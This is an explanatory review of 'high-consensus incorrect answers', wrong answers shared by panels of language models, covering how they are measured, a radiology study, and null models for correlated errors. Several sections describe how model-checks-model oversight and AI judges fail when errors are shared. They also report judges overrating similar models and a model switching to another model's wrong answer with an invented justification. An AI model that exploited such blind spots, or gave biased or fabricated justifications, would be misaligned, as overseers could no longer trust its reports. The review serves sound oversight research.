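# High-consensus incorrect answers from language models: measuring them, explaining them and overseeing systems that produce them

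## What a high-consensus incorrect answer is and why it is counted separately

A high-consensus incorrect answer is a wrong answer that most or all of a group of language models give to the same question. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. People who depend on them often check for mistakes by asking the same model again, asking a different one, or building a system in which several models vote. These checks reveal a mistake only when the answers differ, so they miss a mistake that every answer contains.

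In one example from *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models a radiology question about a patient with two lesions. A biopsy of the lesion in the lung had found adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland tissue, and a positive stain for the marker CDX-2 suggested it had started in the gut. The other lesion was elsewhere on the scan. Thirty-two models chose "chest wall metastasis of rectal adenocarcinoma", meaning that the same cancer had spread. One chose the reference answer, encapsulated fat necrosis, a benign, walled-off patch of dead fat.

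In their written reasons, the models cited the biopsy and the stain as decisive. The researchers concluded that the models took the question to be about the lesion that the biopsy had already explained, and so dismissed the benign options. If so, the models all gave the same striking detail too much weight, but did not share a false medical belief. This interpretation is plausible, but it relies on the models' own explanations, which may not reflect what drove the choice.

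The 34 models form a *panel*, a set of models that answer the same question separately. Repeated answers from a single model also make a panel, because most models choose their words partly at random and can answer differently each time. Researchers mark the panel against an *answer key*, a set of reference answers. "Incorrect" always means incorrect according to the key, and keys sometimes contain errors. The *majority fraction*, M, is the share of the panel that chose the most common answer. *Robustness of correctness*, R, is the share that chose the correct one. For the fat necrosis question, M was 0.94 and R was 0.03.

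Each study has to choose and state its own threshold for "high consensus". Farajiamiri and colleagues required M of at least 0.8 and R below 0.4. Given that condition on M, any cut-off for R between 0.2 and 0.8 would pick out the same questions, because R is at most 0.2 when at least 80 percent of a panel agree on a wrong option and at least 0.8 when they agree on the right one.

Other researchers have named particular forms of high-consensus incorrect answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it "false agreement" when two models accept the same false claim. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that one model repeats across its samples.

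### Three things called confidence

People describe models as "confident" in three senses:

- *Stated confidence* is what a model says about its own certainty, for instance "I am 90 percent sure".
- *Self-consistency* is the degree to which repeated samples from one model give the same answer.
- *Cross-model agreement* is the degree to which different models give the same answer.

In the fat necrosis case, each model answered only once, so the votes measure agreement between models but not how consistently any one model would have repeated its answer.

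A model's self-consistency can be much higher than its agreement with other models, because two models can each repeat a different answer almost every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 participants from a graduate computing course drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 89 percent of its samples on average. In a smaller follow-up, three Claude models matched GPT-4.1's most common answer on only 48 to 63 percent of 46 questions.

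Stated confidence is a weak guide as well. On a sample of 50 questions, Ding found a rank correlation with correctness of 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.31 for self-consistency, but the sample was too small to show which is better. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that models' stated confidence tracks their predictions of how much other models will agree, and does not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

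Users do not always distinguish the three. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants said one reason they felt more confident in an answer was that ChatGPT had given it several times. They took self-consistency as a sign that the answer was true.

### What a supervisor sees

Suppose a supervisor, meaning the person or program that decides whether to accept an answer, receives answers to one question from ten models and has no answer key. If one model makes an isolated error, the tally is nine to one, and the supervisor can go with the majority or look into the odd answer. If the models split five, three and two, the supervisor cannot tell from the tally which answer is right, but can see that the question needs attention. If all ten models make the same error, the supervisor cannot detect it from the tally, which is ten to nothing, as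 it is when all ten are right.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, compare this to a group of physicians who agree from the start. The vote count is the same whether they all know the answer or all share a misconception. The researchers sampled a medical question-answering system eight times per question on US licensing-exam questions, and 100 of its 746 immediately unanimous answers were wrong.

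A near-unanimous panel can even mislead the supervisor. On the fat necrosis question, the one model with the right answer would have seemed to be the only one making a mistake.

### The argument for separate treatment

The argument for treating these errors as a category of their own has four steps.

Many oversight systems have one language model check another and let the answer through if the two agree. Gorbett and colleagues call false agreement the blind spot of such systems, since neither model flags the error. The person who receives the wrong answer then has no sign that it is doubtful, and people do follow wrong answers. In a randomised trial that Wang and colleagues cite, physicians who saw erroneous suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, even though they had training in AI and were free not to consult the model.

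Consulting more models can increase confidence in an answer without making it more accurate. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 25 answers per question from each of five open models and tried five ways of combining them. Extra samples raised consensus, but no method consistently beat a single answer. This result applies to questions whose answers can't be checked externally. Extra samples do help in mathematics and programming, where software can often test each candidate answer.

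The same thing happens in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent and the best single model scored 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The gap between the vote and the best model is weak evidence of shared errors, because an equal vote can score lower simply by including weak models. Stronger evidence is that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

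Agreement does make people more confident in an answer. In the experiments reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions, saw advice from one or more AI advisers, and could then change their minds. The advisers were simple decision-tree programs, with explanations written by GPT-4o. When participants started with the right answer and a panel of three advisers unanimously gave the wrong one, they kept their answer in 21 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the task. When one of the three dissented, they kept it in 60 to 75 percent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which people relied more on an AI system when its parts agreed, although the agreement carried no information about whether the system was right. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a majority of agreeing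 AI agents quickly raised people's confidence.

Third, a second opinion from another company's model often fails on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Having the same developer raised that rate by only about two percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. More accurate models matched each other's errors more often, which makes checking one leading model against another less reliable. Ding saw the same pattern in a small sample, where GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them. A second opinion still exposes errors the two models don't share, but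 when both give the same wrong answer, the user has more reason to believe it.

Fourth, the same mistake recurs across users and institutions. The participants in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, yet on 28 percent of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tried them. On average, though, only two or three people ran each question under a given condition. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Part of that gap is harmless, because perfect judges would also tend to reject the same unsuitable applicants. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way cannot escape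 the error by applying elsewhere. The Gradient Institute (2026), a research organisation, makes the general point that adding agents does not catch a flaw that every agent has.

An accuracy score doesn't show how often models give the same wrong answer. In a hypothetical example, two systems each answer 1,000 questions. In each system, one model answers and another checks, and each model is right 900 times. The systems differ only in how often their two models give the same wrong answer. All other errors are on questions that the other model gets right.

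| Invented example, 1,000 questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the answering model | 900 | 900 |
| Questions on which both models give the same wrong answer | 10 | 70 |
| Questions on which the models disagree | 180 | 60 |
| Errors of the answering model that the checker exposes | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 7.4% |

A supervisor without an answer key would probably prefer System B because its models agree more often and it sends fewer questions to a human, yet it lets through seven times as many errors. Gorbett and colleagues describe the general case for two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept 10 percent and 5 percent of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time when their errors are independent, and as much as 5 percent of the time when the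 weaker model repeats all of the better model's errors. The weaker model therefore exposes anywhere from nine tenths of the better model's errors, when errors are independent, to none of them.

### Objections

How often models agree on a wrong answer depends heavily on the questions. Of the 169 questions that Farajiamiri and colleagues used, one met their threshold for a high-consensus incorrect answer when the models answered unaided, and three did when the models first read a report compiled from reference articles. Errors this rare may not seem to need their own category, and a hospital with limited time for checking could reasonably worry more about ordinary mistakes. But the system that Wang and colleagues tested was wrong in 13 percent of its unanimous answers on the licensing exam and in 79 percent on a set of expert-level questions.

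Agreement is also usually a sign that an answer is correct, so a supervisor who learned to distrust it would lose useful information. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents vote on medical questions, read a shared summary and vote again. When the agents ended up unanimous on licensing-exam questions, they were right 81 to 94 percent of the time if they had agreed from the start, and 58 to 63 percent of the time if the first vote had been two to one. Ding found a positive correlation between self-consistency and correctness in all twelve comparisons, though it was weak in several.

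The radiology study reports a correlation of 0.88 between majority fraction and robustness of correctness, but much of that follows from the definitions, because the two numbers are the same whenever the majority is right. A fairer comparison is the median size of the majority, which was 88 percent of the models when the majority was right and 56 percent when it was wrong.

The most serious objection is that the questions may simply be hard or flawed. A hard question with one tempting wrong option will mislead many models, as it would many students, and some questions have the wrong answer in the key. Ding noted that a minority of the GPQA questions looked ambiguous or mislabelled. The fat necrosis question may also be flawed, because the models received a written description and no images. Farajiamiri and colleagues acknowledge that the text of another of their cases lacked the details needed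 to tell the keyed diagnosis from the more common one that most models chose.

There is more reason to count high-consensus incorrect answers separately if models choose the same wrong option more often than question difficulty can explain, or if a supervisor cannot tell in advance which questions are hard. Otherwise, if hard and faulty questions account for most shared errors, a separate category adds little, and the sensible response is to write better questions and flag difficult ones.

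## Measuring agreement and flagging wrong majorities

How often models agree on a wrong answer depends partly on how researchers count. They choose a panel of models and a set of questions, collect one answer from each model, decide which answers count as the same, score each question and apply a threshold. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) revises the study that supplied the fat necrosis case. The paper and the March 2026 preprint together give enough detail to follow each step and check the results.

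### Choosing the panel and the questions

R is the chance that a model drawn at random from the panel is right, so it depends on which models are in the panel. The models in the radiology panel ranged from Qwen 2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, a rough measure of a model's size), to Kimi K2.5, with a trillion. Without help, the smallest model scored 37 percent and the best, DeepSeek-R1, scored 88 percent.

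Small models tend to obscure a consensus among the large ones. Ten of the 34 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Suppose the other 24 all choose the same wrong option, while the ten small ones guess and spread evenly over four options. Two or three of the ten will choose that wrong option by chance. M would be 1 for the large models alone, but for all 34 it will be 0.76 or 0.79, which is below a threshold of 0.8.

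Related models can have the opposite effect. The panel includes seven Qwen models, six built on Meta's Llama, five from OpenAI and four from Google's Gemma family. Suppose all seven Qwen models choose one option and the other 27 models split 21 to 6 in its favour. M is then 28 out of 34, or 0.82. If the Qwen models shared a single vote, M would be 22 out of 28, or 0.79, and the question would no longer count as high-consensus.

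Choosing models from different families may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models with probes, simple classifiers that read a true-or-false judgement from a model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but the two models accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9 percent of the time, against 9.8 percent). With another kind of probe, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, and the researchers concluded that a model's own error rate matters more than its family.

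Panel size also affects how strict a threshold is, because votes come in whole numbers. A threshold of 0.8 requires all three votes on a panel of three, four on a panel of five, and 28 on a panel of 34.

Farajiamiri and colleagues used 169 text-only questions. Of these, 104 describe clinical cases and have four options, and 65 resemble German radiology board examination questions and have five. The case questions had no wrong options, so GPT-4o and o3 drafted them and a radiologist reviewed the drafts. Wrong options that one language model proposes as plausible may be unusually likely to mislead others, and o3 was also on the panel.

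### Collecting the answers

The models must answer separately, or the scores will measure their influence on one another as well as their agreement. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that language models conform to answers they are shown, small models most of all. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), Kimi K2.6 correctly answered "Macaronesia" on its own, but switched to "Canary Islands" after seeing another model's wrong answer, and justified the change with a category that did not appear in its source text.

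In the radiology study, each model answered each question once alone and once with a report, giving 11,492 answers. The researchers used the least random setting that each model allowed. They then used software to identify the chosen option in each response, which is difficult when a response discusses several. An automated check marked each response right or wrong, and for wrong responses, a matching rule took the last option stated as the model's vote. The researchers compared the automated marks with their own on 100 responses and found no differences, but the error rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent.

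### Deciding when two answers are the same

On multiple-choice questions, two models agree if they pick the same letter. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, and grouping mistakes can raise or lower M. A wrong consensus looks like disagreement if the method separates answers that mean the same thing, and scattered errors look like a consensus if it merges answers that differ.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) set out the approach that much later work builds on. It counts two answers as the same if each implies the other in the context of the question. A classifier judges each pair in both directions, and matching answers are grouped together. On 300 hand-labelled outputs, the classifier was right 92.7 percent of the time for one question set and 95.5 percent for another. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers, and 34 answers could need as many as 561.

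This test can be too strict. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which two responses correctly describe what happens when ice is heated, but the classifier finds no two-way implication because they present the information in a different order. Extra detail in one answer can cause the same problem. The alternative is to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose embeddings are close together. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) attaches the question to each answer first, because short answers carry little meaning alone. This method may wrongly group answers such as "5 mg" and "50 mg", which are similar as text but very different as prescriptions.

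Neither approach is clearly better. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groupings by a language model, an entailment classifier and an embedding method with groupings by a person. All the automated methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures of match, where 1 is perfect.

After grouping the answers, the researcher can count the models in each group. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of entropy that uses only these counts, which suits a panel where each model answers once.

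Computing R is easier than computing M because it only requires comparing each answer with the key. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that recent language models, even small ones, make this comparison about as consistently as human graders when the models are given the reference answer. But M also requires comparing the wrong answers with each other, and matching answers to the key accurately doesn't help with that.

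Some kinds of answer remain hard to grade. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), three language models graded free-text answers to 150 news questions and disagreed most on heavily paraphrased Russian and French answers and on answers surrounded by long explanations. Scores also depended on the format, with GPT-5's accuracy about 15 percent lower when it had no options to choose from. R from a multiple-choice test may therefore be too optimistic for ordinary use.

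Whether a unanimous answer counts as wrong can depend on its units. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. In one case, all four gave an energy of 1900 kJ/mol and the key had 11.44 kJ/g, which is the same quantity per gram. The researchers counted this as a real shared error because the models had all used the same convention, but a grader that converted units would have marked all four correct.

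It makes sense to review the most common wrong answers by hand before trusting the count. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, collected 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to check them all. It reviewed every answer that occurred at least six times, added the acceptable ones to the key and marked all the models again. High-consensus wrong answers are common by definition, so this review covers the ones that matter most here. Ding, for example, found a question where the key was B and all four models answered D.

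### Computing the scores

Suppose N models answer a question, and n(o) of them choose option o. The three scores are:

- Majority fraction: M = (largest n(o)) / N
- Robustness of correctness: R = (number of models that chose the correct option) / N
- Shannon entropy: H = −Σ p(o) ln p(o), where p(o) = n(o)/N and the sum covers every option that received a vote

Entropy measures how spread out the votes are. It is zero when every model agrees and highest when the votes divide evenly, reaching 1.39 with four options and 1.61 with five. Like M, it does not depend on which answer is correct.

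If 28 of 34 models choose the same wrong option and the other 6 choose the right one, M is 28/34, or 0.82, and R is 6/34, or 0.18. Entropy is 0.824 × 0.194 + 0.176 × 1.735, or about 0.47. The table compares this with other votes.

| Votes from 34 models | M | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 on one wrong option, 6 right | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 28 right, 6 on one wrong option | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
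| 28 on one wrong option, 2 right, 2 on each of two other options | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 33 right, 1 wrong | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.13 |

The top two rows have the same M and H, although the majority is wrong in one and right in the other. Only R distinguishes them, and R requires an answer key. H includes some information about the minority that M does not.

Entropy values also depend on the base of the logarithm. The 28-to-6 vote has an entropy of 0.47 with natural logarithms and 0.67 with base-2 logarithms, so a study has to state which base it used.

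### Applying the threshold

Farajiamiri and colleagues flagged questions with M of at least 0.8 and R below 0.4. When M is at least 0.8, R can only be very high or very low, so this rule flags every question on which a large majority is wrong.

The R condition would matter only if the threshold for M dropped to 0.6 or lower. At that level, 55 percent could agree on a wrong answer while 45 percent gave the correct one, and the rule would exclude the question.

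### Results of the radiology study

For each question, all 34 models read the same report, but each chose its own answer. To produce the report, one language model extracted key terms from the question, and another, GPT-4o-mini, searched the reference site Radiopaedia for each answer option and summarised the evidence for and against it. This method came from an earlier study, *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*.

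| 34 models, 169 questions | Answering alone | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Median entropy H | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Median majority fraction M | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mean robustness R | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Questions with R of at least 0.8 | 50% | 72% |
| Questions with R below 0.4 | 9% | 11% |
| Wrong majorities | 16 | 20 |
| Flagged cases (M ≥ 0.8, R < 0.4) | 1 | 3 |
| Rank correlation of M and R | 0.88 | 0.87 |
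| Median M when the majority was right | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Median M when the majority was wrong | 0.56 | 0.59 |

With the report, the typical question had an M of 0.97 and an entropy of 0.13, which correspond to a vote of 33 to 1. Most of this extra agreement was on correct answers, as M rose on 95 questions where the majority was correct and on 11 where it was incorrect. The report moved many questions from middling to high robustness, but the share where most models failed also grew slightly.

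Accuracy fell sharply on some questions after the models read the report. On one board question, 25 fewer models were right, leaving at most two correct out of 34. On the fat necrosis question, four models abandoned the popular wrong answer, reducing M from 0.94 to 0.82, but the number of correct models stayed at one.

The benefit depended heavily on which models were in the panel. Mean accuracy rose from 60 to 73 percent among the ten models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and from 80 to 85 percent among the other 24. The small models, less than a third of the panel, account for more than half of the additional correct answers. A hospital considering only large models should expect a smaller gain than the headline figures.

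The researchers also tested 15 of the models with no help, with raw passages from Radiopaedia, and with the written report. Median R was 0.80, 0.87 and 0.93 respectively. Passages alone made the models agree more, but the average gain in R was only 0.02 and not statistically significant, which suggests that a search can increase agreement without making models much more accurate. Adding the written report increased R by a further 0.03, which was significant.

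These 15 models were probably no more divided than the full panel, although their median entropies of 0.70, 0.57 and 0.35 look high beside its 0.48. The three values exactly match votes of 13–1–1, 13–2 and 14–1 if calculated with base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the same votes would give 0.49, 0.39 and 0.24.

### How serious the errors were

Two radiologists and a senior resident rated the harm that could follow if a clinician chose each wrong option. They did not know which options the models had picked. The published paper combines their ratings and classes 25 percent of the options as low severity, 52 percent as moderate and 23 percent as high.

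The raters barely agreed, however. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.02 in the preprint. The published version revised it to 0.18, which the researchers still call minimal. They treat the ratings as exploratory.

These percentages also do not show how harmful the models' errors were. The researchers describe the 572 rated items as incorrect model outputs, but 572 is the number of wrong options in the questions: three for each of the 104 case questions and four for each of the 65 board questions. The models gave 1,477 wrong answers without the report and 1,082 with it. An option that no model chose therefore counts as much as one that 30 models chose.

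### Checking the numbers

Some of the study's figures cannot be right as reported. On the board questions, the study reports a median M of 0.15 for wrong majorities when the models answered alone. With 34 models and five options, some option must receive at least seven votes, so M cannot be below 0.21.

The explanation is in the published paper. The researchers calculated M from only the four options that both question sets share, leaving out votes for option E. They expected this to have little effect because E was the correct answer to only three board questions. But on those three questions, the correct answer could not win, however many models chose it.

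For example, the preprint lists board question 9 as having a wrong majority in both conditions, with an M of 0.06 when the models had the report. But another table in the same preprint shows that 31 of the 34 models answered it correctly with the report, and its entropy of 0.35 matches a 31–2–1 vote.

If the other two questions had the same problem, the real number of wrong majorities was 13 without the report and 17 with it, instead of 16 and 20. The robustness scores, which include option E, support this correction. One board question scores below 0.4 without the report and three do with it, which matches the number of wrong board majorities left after removing the three suspect questions. The increase is still four, because removing them lowers both totals by three.

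The omission may also have kept some cases from being flagged. If nearly all the models had wrongly chosen E on a board question, the calculation would have missed it. This may have happened with the question that at most two models answered correctly after reading the report. It was not flagged, so either the wrong votes were divided or many of them went to E.

The case questions have no option E, so they give a cleaner comparison of right and wrong majorities. The median M was 0.85 for right majorities and 0.58 for wrong ones without the report, and 0.96 and 0.67 with it. Wrong majorities were smaller than right ones in both conditions, but both kinds grew when the models had the report.

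M and R also differ on some questions with a correct majority, where they should be equal. Of the 20 questions for which the preprint gives individual scores, 18 had a correct majority when the models answered alone. On nine of those, R is lower than M, by as much as 0.20. The scoring procedure probably explains the gap. An ambiguous response would count towards M but not R if the last option it stated was correct but the automated check marked it wrong. Mean R may therefore be somewhat too low, and part of its increase could come from the report making answers easier to score.

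A smaller discrepancy is that the study gives the mean entropy with the report as 0.40 overall but as 0.20 and 0.38 for the two question sets. An overall mean cannot be higher than the means of both sets. The correct figure is about 0.31, which also fits the reported average drop of 0.19 from 0.50.

The four flagged cases, which involve three different questions, remain despite these problems. But the comparison between one case without the report and three with it is sensitive to the threshold. All three cases with the report had exactly 28 votes for the wrong answer, the minimum needed to reach 0.8. A threshold of 0.85, which requires 29 votes, would flag none with the report and still one without it, so the report would seem to eliminate the problem. A threshold of about two thirds would flag around seven of the case questions with the report and at most six without it.

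The numbers are also too small to estimate a rate precisely. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.01 to 3.3 percent for one case in 169, and 0.4 to 5.1 percent for three. Because the same questions appear in both conditions, a better test uses only the questions whose status changed. Two became flagged with the report and none stopped being flagged. If changes in either direction were equally likely, both changes would be in the same direction half the time.

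The rise in wrong majorities is not conclusive either. Even if four questions changed from a right majority to a wrong one and none changed back, the same test would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

All three flagged questions came from the set whose wrong options were drafted by language models. This fits the suspicion that such options are especially tempting, but that set contains most of the questions, and three picked at random from the 169 would all come from it 23 percent of the time.

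## Testing whether models share errors more than expected

Models in a panel would sometimes agree on wrong answers even if they had nothing in common. To claim that they share errors more than expected, a researcher has to specify how often they would agree if their errors were independent. This specification is called a *null model*.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors because accurate models mostly agree by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that two independent models will both be right on 81 percent of questions if each is 90 percent accurate, but on only 25 percent if each is 50 percent accurate. An agreement rate of 82 percent would therefore be unremarkable for the more accurate pair but very surprising for the less accurate one.

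### Agreement when both models are wrong

One solution is to look only at questions that both models got wrong. A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so a second model choosing among them at random would match the first model's answer with probability 1/(k − 1). That is 1/3 for four options and 1/9 for ten.

Kim and colleagues applied this measure to two public leaderboards. The 60 percent agreement described earlier, against a chance level of 33 percent, came from 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. The other leaderboard, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. Most of those questions have ten options but some have as few as three, so the average chance level is 12.7 percent. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 42.3 percent of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM agreed more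 often than chance would predict.

A few pairs of models made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, for example, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Agreement that close suggests a common origin, whichever baseline is used for expected agreement, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

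The researchers then used regression to see which features of a pair went with higher agreement.

| Change in agreement when both are wrong, in percentage points | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| First model's accuracy one standard deviation higher | +1.4 | +5.5 |
| Second model's accuracy one standard deviation higher | +1.3 | +5.4 |
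| Extra change when both are one standard deviation above average | +2.3 | +2.6 |

On HELM, these figures imply 74 percent agreement between two models from different developers if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52 percent if both are one standard deviation below. Accuracy mattered less on Hugging Face, where a shared developer or architecture made more difference. The regression explained 61 percent of the variation between pairs on HELM and 34 percent on Hugging Face.

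In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers correlated the models' deviations from human ratings with one another. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction.

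Shared errors also distort scores when one model's answers serve as the answer key for others. Kim and colleagues used each developer's most accurate model as a judge in this way. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and to underrate more accurate ones.

A model gains undeserved credit when it makes the same mistake as the judge, and loses deserved credit when it is right and the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and a weaker model gets 600. Both are wrong on 180 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 108 of those. The weaker model is right on only 20 questions that the judge missed. It therefore gains 108 points and loses 20, scoring 688 instead of 600 when graded by the judge. If their wrong answers matched only at the chance rate of one third, it would still score 640. Some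 of the inflation therefore comes from the gap in accuracy, and the rest from the extra matching.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. The newest in the résumé test included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet.

### A similarity score that adjusts for accuracy

Goel and colleagues count agreement on right answers too, then subtract the amount that the two models' accuracies would produce by chance. They call their score Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. When each model gives a single answer and every question has k options, it is:

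- Observed agreement: c_obs = share of questions on which the two models give the same answer
- Expected agreement: c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies
- CAPA: κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. A score of 1 means they always agree, and a negative score means they agree less often than independent models would.

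For example, suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10. Observed agreement is 0.76. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653, so κ is 0.107/0.347, or 0.31.

The models tend to be right and wrong on the same questions, which accounts for most of that score, rather than which wrong option they chose. If their wrong answers had matched only at the chance rate, κ would still be 0.23.

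The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. If one model splits its probability 49–51 between two options and another splits it 51–49, their top choices differ even though their probabilities are almost the same. A comparison of single answers would miss this similarity.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. They measured similarity and accuracy separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models are often accurate too, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct,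 compared with 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51 percent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41 percent.

To see how similarity varied with capability, they sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. They also found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which makes question difficulty a less likely explanation for the trend. But this does not show how much similarity would remain if the baseline allowed for difficulty.

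### Tempting options and hard questions

Both studies assume that if models were independent, their wrong answers would spread evenly over the wrong options. That is hard to defend, because test writers try to make wrong options tempting, and some options are more tempting than others. If three quarters of the wrong answers to each question fall on one option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same option 59 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues' figure for HELM was 60 percent. They acknowledge that their measure ignores differences between wrong options and between questions.

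Models and people choose some of the same wrong options. In the reading-comprehension study *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), the models' most popular wrong option matched the students' on 54 percent of questions, compared with 35 percent for random choice. The correlation between how often models and students chose each wrong option was modest, at 0.32, so models apparently favor many wrong options that students don't.

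Models may also prefer certain answer letters. In a test by Ding, GPT-4.1 chose D about 15 percent of the time, even after he shuffled the options. To estimate how much agreement such preferences would produce, Ding shuffled each model's wrong answers across questions, keeping the number of times it chose each letter the same. GPT-4.1 would then have matched each of three Claude models on 27 to 38 percent of the questions that both got wrong, but it actually matched them on 50 to 71 percent. Letter preferences therefore explain little of the agreement in this sample, although the comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 covered only 12 questions and was not statistically significant.

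A single unusual model can make a pattern look shared. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill would explain. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

Even a uniform baseline can be miscalculated. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs, found that the most popular wrong option received 53 to 65 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the language, and compared this with 33 percent. But the most popular wrong option will usually receive more than a third of the wrong answers even when models guess. If three models choose at random among three wrong options, its average share is 63 percent. The 87 percent figure in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* may have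 a similar problem. If it is also the share of the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as perfect agreement.

### A baseline from other models

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by Tieman and Markou (2026) provides a newer measurement and a better baseline. They tested 38 model configurations, including newer models such as GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions and collected five answers per question from each. For each pair, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer among the cases where at least one was wrong.

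The baseline for a pair of models depends on how often wrong answers from the other 36 models matched on the same questions. A tempting wrong option therefore raises both the expected and the observed agreement. On multiple-choice questions, wrong answers from different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if they were spread evenly across the wrong options.

Some excess agreement remained after this correction. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement on wrong answers, the excess averaged 0.17 for the fifth of model pairs whose writing was most alike by the researchers' measure, and 0.09 for the fifth whose writing was least alike. But Tieman and Markou note that the baseline still assumes a given model is equally likely to fail on every question, so some or all of the remaining excess could come from questions that are hard for both models.

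The choice of baseline mattered much less for ranking pairs of models. On most of the multiple-choice sets, this score and CAPA ranked the pairs in nearly the same order. Someone could therefore use either score to choose the least similar pair, but would have to justify the baseline to claim that models agree more than expected.

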